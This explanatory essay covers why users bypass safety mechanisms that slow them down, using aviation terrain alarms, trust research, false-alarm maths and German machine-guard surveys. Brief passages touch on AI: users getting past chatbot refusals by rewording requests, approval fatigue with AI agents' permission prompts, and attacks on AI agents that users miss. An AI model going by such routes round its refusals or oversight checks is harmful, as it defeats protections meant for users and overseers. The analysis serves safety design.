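# Safety measures that cost performance: whether users bypass them, and what trust and explanations change

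## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A *safety mechanism* is any device, software or procedure that warns about, blocks or corrects an action to prevent harm. Examples include an alarm that sounds when an aircraft flies too close to the ground, a guard that stops a machine when a worker opens it, and a prompt that asks a programmer for permission before an AI agent deletes a file. Most take time, attention or control away from the work they protect. Safety researchers often argue that users ignore, override or disable mechanisms that slow them down, and that users' trust in a mechanism therefore determines how much protection it gives in practice.

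On June 25, 2015, a Promech Air floatplane on a sightseeing tour hit a mountainside near Ketchikan, Alaska, killing all nine people on board. The plane had a terrain awareness and warning system, which checks the aircraft's position against a terrain database and calls out "pull up" when the plane gets too close to the ground. Investigators found no fault in the aircraft. The alarm was silent because a cockpit switch was set to "inhibit", which turns off the spoken and displayed alerts.

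The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision with Terrain, Promech Air, Inc., de Havilland DHC-3 N270PA, Ketchikan, Alaska* (2017), describes a conflict between two federal rules. One required terrain-warning equipment that sounds an alert below 700 feet above the ground in cruise, while the other allowed this plane to cruise at 500 feet. Pilots flying lawfully between those heights therefore set off the alarm repeatedly, and several tour pilots told investigators that frequent needless alerts led them to silence it. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* lists four crashes outside Promech in which the terrain warnings were off, at Aleknagik in 2010, Saint Mary's in 2013, Juneau in 2015 and Togiak in 2016.

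It is uncertain how many lives a working alarm would have saved. The NTSB attributed the Ketchikan crash to the pilot's decision to fly on into cloud and to a company culture that tolerated flying in hazardous weather. Its statement of probable cause did not mention the switch. However, *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS) Nuisance Alerts*, a 2023 notice from the FAA, the federal aviation regulator, says that some aircraft had hit terrain that their pilots might have avoided with the alerts on. In *Crash of Ravn Connect Flight 3153*, its report on the Togiak crash, the NTSB reported that the equipment's maker had simulated what the crew would have heard on an estimated flight path. The simulation produced a caution 46 seconds before impact and a "pull up" warning ten seconds later. It also produced "pull up" warnings for most of the earlier flight, so the crew would already have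 heard many unnecessary warnings before the one that mattered.

### Three propositions

The general claim contains three propositions, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others:

1. Performance costs lead to bypass. The more a mechanism takes from the user's task, the more often users make it ineffective.
2. Trust reduces bypass. Users who expect a mechanism to help them leave it on and heed it, even at some cost.
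3. Transparency builds the right trust. Users who can learn what a mechanism does, why, and how reliably, come to trust it about as much as it deserves.

The Alaskan crashes closely fit the claim that users bypass safety measures that reduce performance, but they don't fit the rest of the claim well. Several Promech pilots told the NTSB that the terrain system was very capable, and the company's president called it a primary tool for avoiding terrain, yet pilots still inhibited its alerts. Ignorance does not explain this either, because people who understood the alarm well had, if anything, a better reason to silence it. The chief pilot of Hageland Aviation, which operated the Togiak flight, testified that low cloud often kept flights below 700 feet and that the certification standard for the equipment did not match the flight rules.

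### Costs, bypasses and overrides

A *performance cost* is whatever a mechanism takes from the user's task, such as time, attention, output, comfort or control. In the Alaskan cockpits, the cost was mostly attention. The Anchorage Daily News (2018) reported that Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, doubted that the pilots could have left the alerts on "without going crazy".

To *bypass* a mechanism is to make it ineffective by disabling it, working around it, or approving or dismissing its prompts without reading them. Users can bypass a mechanism even if it has no off switch. In 1987 a Conrail locomotive ran past its signals into the path of an Amtrak passenger train, and investigators found tape over a whistle in the cab that could have warned the engineer to slow down. Train crews sometimes muffled these whistles because the sound annoyed them, according to the Los Angeles Times'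 *Warning Whistle in Train Disabled, Investigator Says* (1987). The NTSB later named the muted whistle as a contributing factor, secondary to the engineer's impairment from marijuana.

An *override* is narrower than a bypass. The user goes ahead despite one warning or intervention, and may be right or wrong to do so. For example, a doctor overrides an allergy alert by reading it and prescribing the drug anyway because the patient has taken it safely for years. If the doctor clicks away every alert unread, that is a bypass of the alert system.

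The difference matters most where a mechanism often produces *nuisance interventions*, meaning warnings, blocks or corrections that the situation did not call for. Overriding a nuisance intervention is the right response. A pilot at 600 feet over a lake in clear weather had good reason to disregard an alert, but the inhibit switch silenced later alerts too. Frantz (2018), in *Hageland Aviation Cessna 208B Grand Caravan*, a presentation for the NTSB, pointed out that the alerts at Togiak would stay off until the pilot pressed the switch again, so pilots could unintentionally fly unprotected for long periods.

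### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

*Trust* here means the user's expectation that a mechanism will help in a situation where they could be harmed. This definition is slightly adapted from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and its extension to machines. Lee and See place trust in a sequence in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. *Reliance* is the behaviour, such as following a system's advice or leaving it switched on. A driver who expects the emergency brake to work trusts it, but a driver may also rely on it by leaving it enabled without having any opinion about it.

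Circumstances often keep people from using a machine they trust. Lee and See note that operators may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also use a machine they don't trust. An operator with a very heavy workload is likely to rely on an automated assistant without trusting it, according to Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, a proposal for judging when autonomous systems are ready for use in space. A trust questionnaire and a record of what people did therefore cannot replace each other.

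Three terms describe whether a user was right to follow or reject a system's output. *Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and going against it when it is wrong. *Overreliance* means accepting its output when it is wrong, as when a programmer keeps faulty code that an assistant suggested. *Underreliance* means rejecting its output when it is right, as when a pilot dismisses a genuine terrain warning.

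| | User follows the system | User goes against the system |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **System is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

If a system is right 90 times in 100, a user who accepts all its answers gets 90 good outcomes and appears to rely on it successfully, but has also accepted ten errors. Simple agreement rates do not separate those errors from the good outcomes, and they also count cases in which the user would have reached the same answer alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) screened 729 search results and kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what users did. Most of those studies split the decision into steps so that researchers could compare a user's answers before and after the advice. Raees and Papangelis argue that measures of trust do not show whether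 reliance is appropriate. Part of the confusion comes from terminology, since some researchers call reliance "demonstrated trust".

Reported trust can rise when it should fall. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), an experiment on AI agents under attack, users who missed the attack often said their trust had gone up. Anyone who looked only at the trust scores would have counted those sessions as successes.

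### Why more trust is not always better

The standard terms for the two errors people make in using automation come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse of automation, and Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause. Their third term, *abuse*, refers to designers and managers automating a function without due regard for its effect on the people who work with it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. Legally requiring a 700-foot alarm in a plane that may cruise at 500 feet comes close to abuse, though here the mismatch was in the regulations.

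Lee and See give an example of each error. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. More trust would have helped the mill operators but not the ship's crew.

According to Lee and See, trust should match what the machine can do. They call this match *calibration*. Overtrust, which exceeds the machine's capability, leads to misuse, and distrust, which falls short of it, leads to disuse. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust differs between better and worse machines. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. Specificity helps explain how the Alaskan pilots could value the terrain map but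 have little use for the alarm in the same unit.

A trusting disposition is a separate concept. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability was constant, against 18.7 per cent for low scorers. Lee and See suggest this may be because trusting people adjust their trust more readily when a machine's performance changes.

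Lee and See distinguish three bases on which people can form trust:

- *Performance* is what the automation does and has done, including its reliability. For a terrain alarm, this is its record of true and needless alerts.
- *Process* is how the automation works and whether its method suits the situation. The alarm compares a satellite position with a terrain database and applies a fixed height threshold.
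- *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within their intent.

Trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and is fragile when it has only one. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues cite a pilot who expected pilots to turn off an automated system after it made a single mistake, as they would if they trusted it only for its performance.

*Transparency* is what users can learn about the three bases, meaning what a mechanism does, why, and how reliably. An *explanation* is one form of transparency, a stated reason for a particular output or intervention. Publishing the terrain alarm's 700-foot threshold makes the alarm more transparent, and a message naming the ridge that set off an alert explains that alert. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, groups explanations, certificates and test results together as "assurances",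 meaning any property or behaviour of an artificial agent that affects a user's trust. Assurances can lower trust as well as raise it, and Israelsen stresses that a change in trust cannot force a change in behaviour. Lee and See add that making information available does not ensure appropriate trust unless its presentation suits the way people form trust. The experiments on AI advice address whether explanations meet that condition.

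### Four kinds of mechanism

How users bypass a safety mechanism depends on what they can do about it. *Warnings*, such as the terrain alarm and the locomotive whistle, leave the action entirely to the user, who can heed them, ignore them or find a way to silence them.

*Approval prompts* stop the work until the user answers, so the easy way to bypass them is to approve without reading. Their typical weakness is *approval fatigue*, which means that users read prompts less carefully as they answer more of them. A programmer may read an AI agent's first ten requests closely and approve the hundredth without reading it.

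*Automatic interventions with an off switch* act without waiting for the user. The F-16 fighter has a system that rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up when it detects an imminent collision with the ground. This system is a *safety filter*, software that monitors a controller or a human operator and changes an action that would lead to danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form. The filter takes the state of the system, $x$, and the input that the pilot or controller wants, $u_{\text{des}}$, and returns the input that the machine will carry out, $u_{\text{act}}$. The filter must first keep the system safe; subject to that, $u_{\text{act}}$ should stay as close as possible to $u_{\text{des}}$, so a safe command passes through unchanged. A nuisance intervention of this kind is worse for the user than a needless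 warning because it takes away control for as long as it lasts.

*Interventions without an off switch* are safety measures that users have no official way to disable, such as a chatbot's refusal to answer. Users can still bypass a refusal by rewording the request or taking it to another product, so removing the off switch changes how they bypass the measure but may not stop them.

Some designs fall in between. After Togiak, the NTSB recommended that the FAA change the equipment standard so that alerts would not stay inhibited indefinitely if the pilot forgot to restore them. Pilots would still have a switch to turn the alerts off temporarily.

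### What counts as evidence

Stated attitudes from surveys and interviews are the most direct evidence about trust and often the only evidence about motive. Without the interviews at Promech, nobody could have connected the switch to nuisance alerts. Stated attitudes are weaker evidence about what people do, since people forget, guess and have reasons to present themselves well. Expert estimates can provide some of the missing information. A factory inspector may be able to estimate fairly well how many machines run with their guards bypassed, even in plants where workers would not admit to it, but the estimate is a judgement and may be wrong where the inspector has overlooked something.

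Recorded behaviour, when the record survives, is better evidence of what people did, but it doesn't show why they did it. At Ketchikan, the stored flight data, the switch in the wreckage and a passenger's photograph all indicated that the alerts were off. At Togiak, the crash had destroyed the memory chip, and scans of the damaged switch were consistent with the alerts having been on. But after a simulation produced almost continuous alarms along the estimated route, the NTSB concluded that the crew had probably inhibited the alerts.

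The best evidence for cause and effect is a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who works with which version of a mechanism, so a later difference between the groups is unlikely to come from the people in them. Experiments can also measure both attitudes and behaviour. *Safety with Agency* (2025) compared drivers who had one of two safety filters with drivers who had none, asked them how much in control they felt, and recorded how far each filter altered their steering and pedal inputs. The usual weakness of experiments is a lack of realism. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven used a simulated AI system and 20 tested novices, and a novice in a short session has not had time to grow tired of an alarm.

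## The argument that users bypass safety measures that slow them down

### The user's sum

The argument starts from a comparison that users make, mostly without noticing, between what a mechanism takes from them and what they believe it saves them from. Suppose each intervention costs the user $c$ in time, attention or control. The user believes that a share $t$ of the interventions is warranted, and expects that ignoring a warranted one would do harm worth $h$. It then pays to keep the mechanism on and heed it when

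$$t \times h > c$$

The variable $t$ represents trust. Dividing both sides by $h$ gives $t > c/h$, so the trust a mechanism needs depends on how much it slows the user down relative to the harm it could prevent. If a programmer needs ten seconds to read a permission prompt, and a bad command would take ten hours to repair, reading the prompts saves time on average if more than one in 3,600 is warranted. If each prompt takes a minute to read, more than one in 600 must be warranted.

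Some mechanisms also burden users when they are not intervening, such as a guard that slows every cycle of a machine, and the benefit of their few warranted interventions has to outweigh that burden too. The harm $h$ includes only harm that users would not have avoided by themselves, so a pilot who can already see the mountain gains little from an accurate warning about it. A German matrix for judging the incentive to bypass machine guards and an account of why people leave AI advice unchecked both rely on the same kind of comparison.

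### Costs to the user, harm to others

A regulator making this calculation for society would use the true share of interventions that are warranted and count the harm to everyone. Users rely on their own estimate of that share and mostly count the effects on themselves. The delay is immediate and certain, while the harm is rare, lies in the future and may fall on someone else.

Suppose that heeding a warning takes one minute, that one warning in 200 is warranted, and that ignoring a warranted one loses the user 100 minutes of work and other people 900. Heeding a warning then saves five minutes on average across everyone, but only half a minute for the user, who spends a full minute on it. A user who understands the risk perfectly therefore still has a reason to bypass the warnings. More information about the danger would not change this user's mind, but having to bear a share of other people's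 losses might.

Online banking was a real case of this kind. Herley (2009) pointed out in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that US banks seemed to cover almost all of their customers' fraud losses, and that federal rules limited customers' liability to 50 dollars if they reported the loss within two days. Customers who put effort into their passwords were therefore mainly protecting the bank. The Alaskan crashes don't fit this pattern, because the pilots ran the same risk as their passengers.

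Society's sum can also come out against a mechanism. Herley, then at Microsoft Research, proposed that security advice does more harm than good unless

$$\Delta\text{Cost} < \Delta p \times H$$

where $\Delta p$ is the reduction in a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim and $H$ is the harm to a victim. He took an attack that hits 1 per cent of users a year and costs each victim ten hours of clearing up. Even advice that stopped the attack completely would have to take each user less than 0.98 seconds a day, or it would waste more time than the attack. For phishing, in which a fake website collects people's passwords, he estimated yearly US losses of 60 million dollars among 180 million online adults. That is 33 cents each, which is worth about 2.6 minutes of a minimum-wage worker's time per year. Security experts were meanwhile teaching people to inspect web addresses, which takes far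 longer.

Herley's most extreme case is the browser warning about a website's certificate, the digital document used to verify the site's identity. He found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved a user from harm. Attackers could avoid the warning by using no certificate, so almost all the warnings people saw came from legitimate sites with expired or badly configured certificates. A user who learned from experience would have put $t$ close to zero.

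His figures date from 2009 and are averages over the whole population, so they don't show what a person with unusually large savings or a determined enemy should do. He also accepted that most of the advice had some benefit. His case is weaker when he moves from these totals to users' reasons. He assumed that people ignore advice because they judge that following it takes too much time and effort, but they might ignore it out of habit or because they have never thought about it, and their behaviour would look the same.

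### The compliance budget

Before Herley, researchers had mostly studied the cost of security inside companies. In *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse recounts that the study she and Adams published in 1999 grew out of the rising cost of password resets at the telephone company BT. The study found that staff circumvented the password policies because they could not cope with the workload these created, and that they also had a poor understanding of the threats. Training should help if ignorance is the main cause, but if the main cause is workload, training adds to it. Herley took the second view and wrote that the security community needed educating more than the users did.

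In later examples, Sasse describes workers who spent 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords, and who had to create four new passwords a year for systems they opened once or twice. They responded by reusing passwords, storing them in email folders and emailing each other restricted documents. Some defeated automatic screen locks with "mouse-jigglers", which keep the pointer moving, or with dipping birds, toys that bob up and down.

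Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) generalised such observations in *The Compliance Budget*. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the burdens and benefits they expected for themselves and those they perceived for the organisation. According to Beautement and colleagues, people comply up to a threshold, after which their compliance falls. Sasse adds that the perceived burden matters more than the measured one, and that it builds up across tasks.

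This changes the user's sum. In the simple inequality, users judge each mechanism by its own cost and benefit. With a budget $B$, the total cost of everything the user complies with also has to stay within a limit:

$$c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n \le B$$

A new measure can then pass the first test and still fail because users have no effort left for it. It may also lead employees to abandon an older, more valuable measure, since tired people don't necessarily drop the least useful one first. A security department could therefore improve protection by abolishing a rule. Measures from different departments draw on the same budget of effort, and no single department sees the total effort required.

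Seventeen interviews can suggest that employees have a limited budget of effort, but they can't measure it, because nobody in such a study observes when an employee runs out. *Comply or die is dead*, a larger interview analysis, covered 126 employees' reasons for breaking security policies and again found a perceived conflict between security and productive work. This suggests the complaint is common, although the evidence is still employees' own accounts.

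### Protection in practice

Beautement and colleagues concluded that compliance can put a cap on how effective security measures are. A simple product makes the cap visible. Let $E$ be a mechanism's efficacy, the share of harm it prevents when it is on and users heed it, and let $U$ be the share of exposure to danger during which both conditions hold. Protection in practice is then

$$P = E \times U$$

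| Mechanism | Efficacy | On and heeded | Protection in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 95% | 40% | 38% |
| Milder | 70% | 90% | 63% |

The stricter mechanism would perform better in any laboratory test that kept it switched on, but the milder one prevents far more harm. It would still prevent more harm if users heeded it only 55 per cent of the time. Protection can never exceed $U$, however effective the mechanism is, so a designer who raises efficacy from 95 to 99 per cent by adding interventions gains nothing if use falls from 40 to 38 per cent.

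The share $U$ depends on both how often a mechanism is on and how often users heed it. If an alarm is on 80 per cent of the time and users heed it in half the cases, $U$ is 40 per cent, although a log of switch positions would show 80 per cent.

Hours of use are also a poor measure of how much danger a mechanism covers, because users don't switch mechanisms off at random. The Alaskan pilots inhibited the terrain alarm on low flights, when they were most likely to need it. Suppose users keep the milder mechanism on for 90 per cent of their hours, but half the danger falls in the other 10 per cent. $U$ is then 50 per cent, and protection drops from 63 to 35 per cent. Hours of use can also understate protection, if people switch the mechanism on when they expect trouble. Anyone estimating protection from usage data needs to know when the mechanism was off as well as for how long.

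### Why most alarms for rare dangers are false

The user's calculation depends heavily on $t$, the share of interventions the user believes are warranted. Even the true share can be low when the danger is rare. Suppose a danger is present in one of every 1,000 cases, and an alarm detects 99 per cent of dangers and sounds falsely in 5 per cent of safe cases. In 100,000 cases, the alarm catches 99 of the 100 dangers but also sounds in 4,995 of the 99,900 safe cases. Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms, or about 2 per cent, are true.

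In general, if danger has probability $p$, the alarm detects a share $d$ of dangers and sounds in a share $f$ of safe cases, the share of true alarms is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Raising the detection rate $d$ from 99 to 100 per cent leaves the share of alarms that are true at about 2 per cent, because safe cases far outnumber dangerous ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent raises that share to about 17 per cent. By the inequality, a user who knows these figures should heed an alarm with the 5 per cent false-alarm rate only if missing a danger is at least about 50 times as bad as stopping to check. With the 0.5 per cent rate, about six times is enough.

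A false-alarm rate that sounds low can also be hard to tolerate if the system makes many decisions. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) tested an alert that warns drivers of hidden hazards, designed to detect as many as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate under a set limit. With limits of 1, 2 and 5 per cent, the alert produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving, the last being more than four a minute. These rates are rough because the recordings contained only about six minutes of hazard-free sound, so 58 an hour corresponds to six actual alarms. They still show why designers should state false alarms per hour of use as well as a percentage.

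Designers can reduce false alarms by making the alarm less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does. Hobbs and colleagues, in their introduction to safety filters, give the example of lift doors. Failing to detect a person in the doorway is dangerous, while a needless stop does little harm because passengers can take the stairs, so designers can accept many false alarms. That many would be intolerable in a system that takes the controls from a pilot.

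### Crying wolf, and trusting silence

People who hear mostly false alarms learn to discount the next one, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. *Tale of Seven Alerts* (2021) describes how repeated false alarms in emergency messages on US mobile phones can lead people to disbelieve all later alerts. Owners of newer phones can also switch off several categories of alert, including warnings of extreme threats, so one agency's false alarms can lead people to stop receiving another agency's alerts.

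*Tale of Seven Alerts* also describes habituation, in which people who have seen a message too often dismiss it without taking in its content. From the outside, this can look identical to the behavior of a user who has lowered $t$. A run of accurate alarms might raise $t$ again, but a habituated user no longer reads the alarm and so may not notice that it has become more accurate. Reducing false alarms directly addresses a lowered $t$. Habituation can occur even when every message is true, and the remedy is to send fewer messages.

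False alarms damage some uses of an alarm more than others. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes compliance as the response when the alarm sounds. Meyer uses "reliance" more narrowly than it has been used so far, to mean acting as if all is well while the alarm is silent.

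The alarm in the worked example is wrong 98 times in 100 when it sounds, but only about once in 95,000 cases when it is silent, because it misses only one of the 100 dangers. A user could sensibly give each alarm just a quick look and still be very confident that there is no danger when it is silent. If an alarm misses many dangers but rarely sounds falsely, users need to respond promptly when it sounds and keep watching for danger when it doesn't.

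Users don't keep the two responses fully separate. Experiments have found that false alarms can also make people less confident that silence means all is well, though the size of this effect varies between studies. Confidence in silence can also grow into overreliance, which *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes as a recognised source of bad outcomes in computerised decision support. Overreliance is worse when an alarm has been inhibited, because its silence then carries no information.

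The right amount of trust in an alarm can be calculated. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) represents trust as the weight a user gives to an alarm, divided by the weight that its accuracy justifies. A value of 1 is right, and higher values are overtrust. The paper scores both the user and the alarm on sensitivity, a standard measure of how well a detector tells danger from safety. A sensitivity of 0 means that the detector cannot tell them apart.

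| User's own sensitivity | Alarm's sensitivity | Best they can reach together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.06 |

Combining a user with an alarm helps most when the two are about equally good. A weak alarm adds little even if the user trusts it perfectly, and a user who overtrusts it can do worse than with no alarm. Undertrusting a weak alarm does almost no harm, so ignoring it is the safer mistake. With a strong alarm, undertrust is the greater danger, because a user who doubts it makes the pair perform worse than the alarm would alone. Meyer and Kuchar assume that the user and the alarm make independent errors and that the user's attention stays the same, though this is often untrue of real alarms. Where these assumptions hold, their model supports the claim that trust affects protection, but only for alarms that deserve trust.

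### Compulsory mechanisms

If users bypass a mechanism whenever it fails their sum, an obvious response is to take the decision away from them. The inequality can accommodate this with one more term, the cost of bypassing, $b$. A user who would be better off without the mechanism will still leave it alone unless

$$c - t \times h > b$$

Removing the off switch and penalizing users who are caught both raise $b$, and a default can raise it too. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) argues that people are much more likely to act securely if security is the default and acting insecurely takes more time or effort. Trust may hardly matter when a mechanism needs nothing further from the user. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, give automatic software updates as an example of a default that removes a human decision.

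This objection holds for mechanisms that work without attention, and it narrows the general claim considerably. It is much weaker for mechanisms that need the user's judgement, because an employer cannot make staff think about the warnings they are forced to see. The office workers whom Sasse describes used a toy bird to defeat a compulsory automatic screen lock. She also lists slower reactions to burdensome security. Some staff stop taking a company laptop, stop answering email from home or leave the organisation, and none of this would appear in a record of rule-breaking.

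Forcing a safety measure on users has another drawback if they cannot see what it is doing. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, consider defences that silently check whether an AI agent's actions match its user's request. These checks require nothing from users, but users who cannot see them also cannot learn how far to trust them, or work out why they have blocked something legitimate. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may hold back adoption, since none of the 21 commercial agent systems they examined used such a check. They also argue that the checks are unreliable, which could explain the lack of adoption instead.

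### Habit and employers

A second objection is that people don't work out whether a safety measure is worth the time it takes. Redmiles and colleagues tested this with an online bank account holding up to five dollars of real money. They told each participant that the account had a 1, 20 or 50 per cent chance of being "hacked" and emptied. Participants could accept an extra login step with a code sent by text message, which they were told would reduce the risk by 50 or 90 per cent. The researchers timed the logins and valued the time at a typical wage for the participants to calculate whether the step was worth accepting. Of the 150 people they invited, 125 completed the first round and 107 also completed a second, with newly assigned risks.

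By this measure, 48 per cent of participants made the better choice in the first round and 58 per cent in the second. With only two options, random choice would be right about half the time, so the first result gives little support to Herley's view that users understand their risks better than the experts do. Participants also erred in both directions. In the lowest-risk conditions the extra step was never worth taking, yet only 33 per cent of participants declined it in the first round. The rest accepted too much protection, which the simple claim that users bypass measures that slow them down would not predict.

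People's first choice predicted their second better than costs or risks did. The odds of choosing the extra step in the second round were 83 times as high for those who had chosen it in the first, and the first choice alone accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in the second. Adding how long participants had taken to sign up and log in raised the figure to 52 per cent, with slower users somewhat less likely to choose the step. Adding the stated risks and the other conditions raised it to 61 per cent. Redmiles and colleagues interpret this as people sticking with their first decision. It could also reflect lasting differences between people, such as a dislike of giving out a phone number, rather than habit.

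A user's first experience with a safety measure therefore matters a great deal. Someone who switches off an alarm during a bad first week may leave it off long after the manufacturer has fixed it, because nothing prompts them to reconsider. If a measure is on by default, users tend to leave it on out of habit, unless the early experience is bad enough to make them look for a way to turn it off.

Employers also influence these decisions. A production target makes every lost minute matter more, a sanction discourages bypassing, and a supervisor who tolerates bypasses weakens that deterrent. The inequality can include all of these, which is convenient but also a weakness. If anything that influences people can count as a drawback or a benefit, the argument can explain every outcome after the fact but predict none. It becomes testable when the drawbacks are measured separately from the behaviour,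 as Redmiles and colleagues did. Where the employer determines most of the drawbacks and benefits, the worker's trust in the mechanism may also have little effect on behaviour, and changing the targets could have more effect than a better explanation.

### When protection invites more risk

The argument so far supports mechanisms that slow users down as little as possible. The theory of *risk compensation* is a reason for caution, because it holds that people who feel protected may take more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, which offset the lives saved by safety regulation. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further and proposed that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at a level they accept, so a protective device makes no lasting difference unless it also changes that level.

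Wilde's best-known evidence is a trial of Munich taxis, in which drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively than drivers without them and had about as many accidents. The main opposing evidence comes from seat belts. Cohen and Einav (2003) studied American seat-belt laws and found that greater belt use reduced deaths, with no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered others more. Both results can hold if the extra risk drivers take depends on the device. Better brakes let a driver go faster and brake later, while a belt helps only in a crash.

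Users can compensate by changing how much attention they pay, as well as how fast they go. Meyer and Kuchar describe an experiment in which people listened for a faint sound while a light indicated when the sound was likely. Participants generally relied on the light too little. But when it was highly accurate, they seemed to listen less carefully and rely on it more, even though the sound alone was still a better guide than the light.

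Risk compensation has to be large to cancel the benefit of a good mechanism. If users respond to protection $P$ by exposing themselves to $k$ times as much danger, the remaining harm is $k \times (1 - P)$ of what it was before. The milder mechanism in the earlier example, with 63 per cent protection, leaves 37 per cent of the harm. Its users would have to take 2.7 times as much risk to lose the whole benefit, whereas users of the stricter one would need to take only 1.6 times as much. If the milder mechanism's users took 20 per cent more risk, protection would fall from 63 to about 56 per cent. The trust that leads users to keep a mechanism on may also lead them to take the extra risk.

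## Machine guards in German factories

Factories are a useful test of the argument because it is easy to see how a guard hinders work, and many workers face that hindrance every shift. Germany's accident insurers, which compensate injured workers and inspect workplaces, have twice surveyed the bypassing of machine guards. Their research institute has also developed a method for finding guards that give workers a reason to bypass them.

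### What guards do and which tasks they obstruct

Here, *safeguard* means a fixed guard, an interlocked guard or a light barrier. A *fixed guard* is a fence or cover, usually held by screws, that keeps people away from moving parts. An *interlocked guard* is a door or hood with a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the guard and prevents a restart until the guard is closed. A *light barrier* sends beams across an opening and stops the machine when a hand or body breaks them. It doesn't block the view or the path to the machine, but it cannot stop flying fragments, so it cannot replace every door.

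Safeguards hinder work little while a machine runs undisturbed, but they get in the way when a worker has to see or reach the moving parts, for example to adjust a tool, find the cause of a fault or measure a half-finished piece. If opening the door stops the machine, the worker cannot get a close look at the movement that causes a jam.

### The 2006 study

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, combined two surveys of metalworking companies. The broader one collected 940 short questionnaires in 2004, mostly at the insurers' training centres. About 65 per cent came from inspectors and safety specialists, and the rest from other people on the courses. On average, respondents estimated that nearly 37 per cent of safeguards were bypassed. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, divide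 this into 14 per cent bypassed permanently and 23 per cent temporarily. Safety specialists who worked in the factories put the total at almost a third.

When asked why people bypass safeguards, respondents most often mentioned saving time, which made up 22 per cent of the answers. Pressure to perform made up 14 per cent and higher output 7 per cent. But most of these respondents were explaining other people's behaviour.

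In the other survey, inspectors on routine visits completed a detailed questionnaire whenever they found a bypassed safeguard or staff pointed one out, and where possible they asked the operator about it. All 202 cases collected were bypasses, so the sample cannot show how often workers put up with an obstructive guard. It also probably contains too many bypasses that are easy to see and too few that involve changes to software.

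Many of the machines gave their operators no safe way to do the job. In the full report, now hosted by DGUV, the insurers' umbrella association, 60 of the 100 machines with safeguards bypassed in automatic mode had no safe provision for the manual work they required. The same was true of 63 of the 82 machines with safeguards bypassed in special modes such as set-up. The report's overview gives a lower share, about 30 to 40 per cent. For example, operators of computer-controlled lathes sometimes smoothed a part with emery cloth. The set-up mode turned too slowly for this, so they did it in automatic mode with the safeguard bypassed. For such a task, the safeguard prevents the work rather than slowing it by a few seconds, and trusting the safeguard more would not make the work possible.

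Operators of the other 40 machines in automatic mode had a safe method available and still bypassed the safeguard. On computer-controlled lathes and milling machines, they complained most often that it slowed them down. On machining centres, which carry out several cutting operations automatically, they complained mainly that it blocked their view. The report describes the complaint about visibility as hard to understand, since coolant and flying chips hide the workpiece even when the door is open. The reason an operator gives for a bypass may therefore not be the real or full reason.

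Operators often left a bypass in place after finishing the task that required it. Respondents thought that operators could quickly reverse 90 per cent of the bypasses, but in 69 per cent of cases operators left them in place for automatic running. A guard that obstructs a monthly adjustment can therefore remain bypassed during normal production. Like the bank customers in the experiment by Redmiles and colleagues, operators tended to stay with a choice they had already made.

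### How operators and inspectors judged the hazard

In the 2006 study, inspectors, safety specialists and operators also rated how much danger each bypass added, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). Inspectors and specialists gave an average rating of 4.23, and operators 2.53. More than half of the inspectors and specialists rated the hazard high or very high, compared with 9 per cent of operators. Of 178 operators, 121 gave a lower rating than the experts did.

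The report treats the experts' ratings as roughly correct and attributes the gap to experience. An operator who has worked a thousand times without injury comes to believe that nothing will ever happen, so the safeguard seems less worth the trouble. But operators who have bypassed a guard also have a reason to play down the danger, especially to an inspector. The accident record somewhat supports the inspectors' view. The 202 cases included 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents, though the report cautions that bypassing may not have been the only cause.

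Better training might narrow the gap, since only about 60 per cent of operators had demonstrably received safety instruction, but it would not help when a machine cannot be set up with the guard closed.

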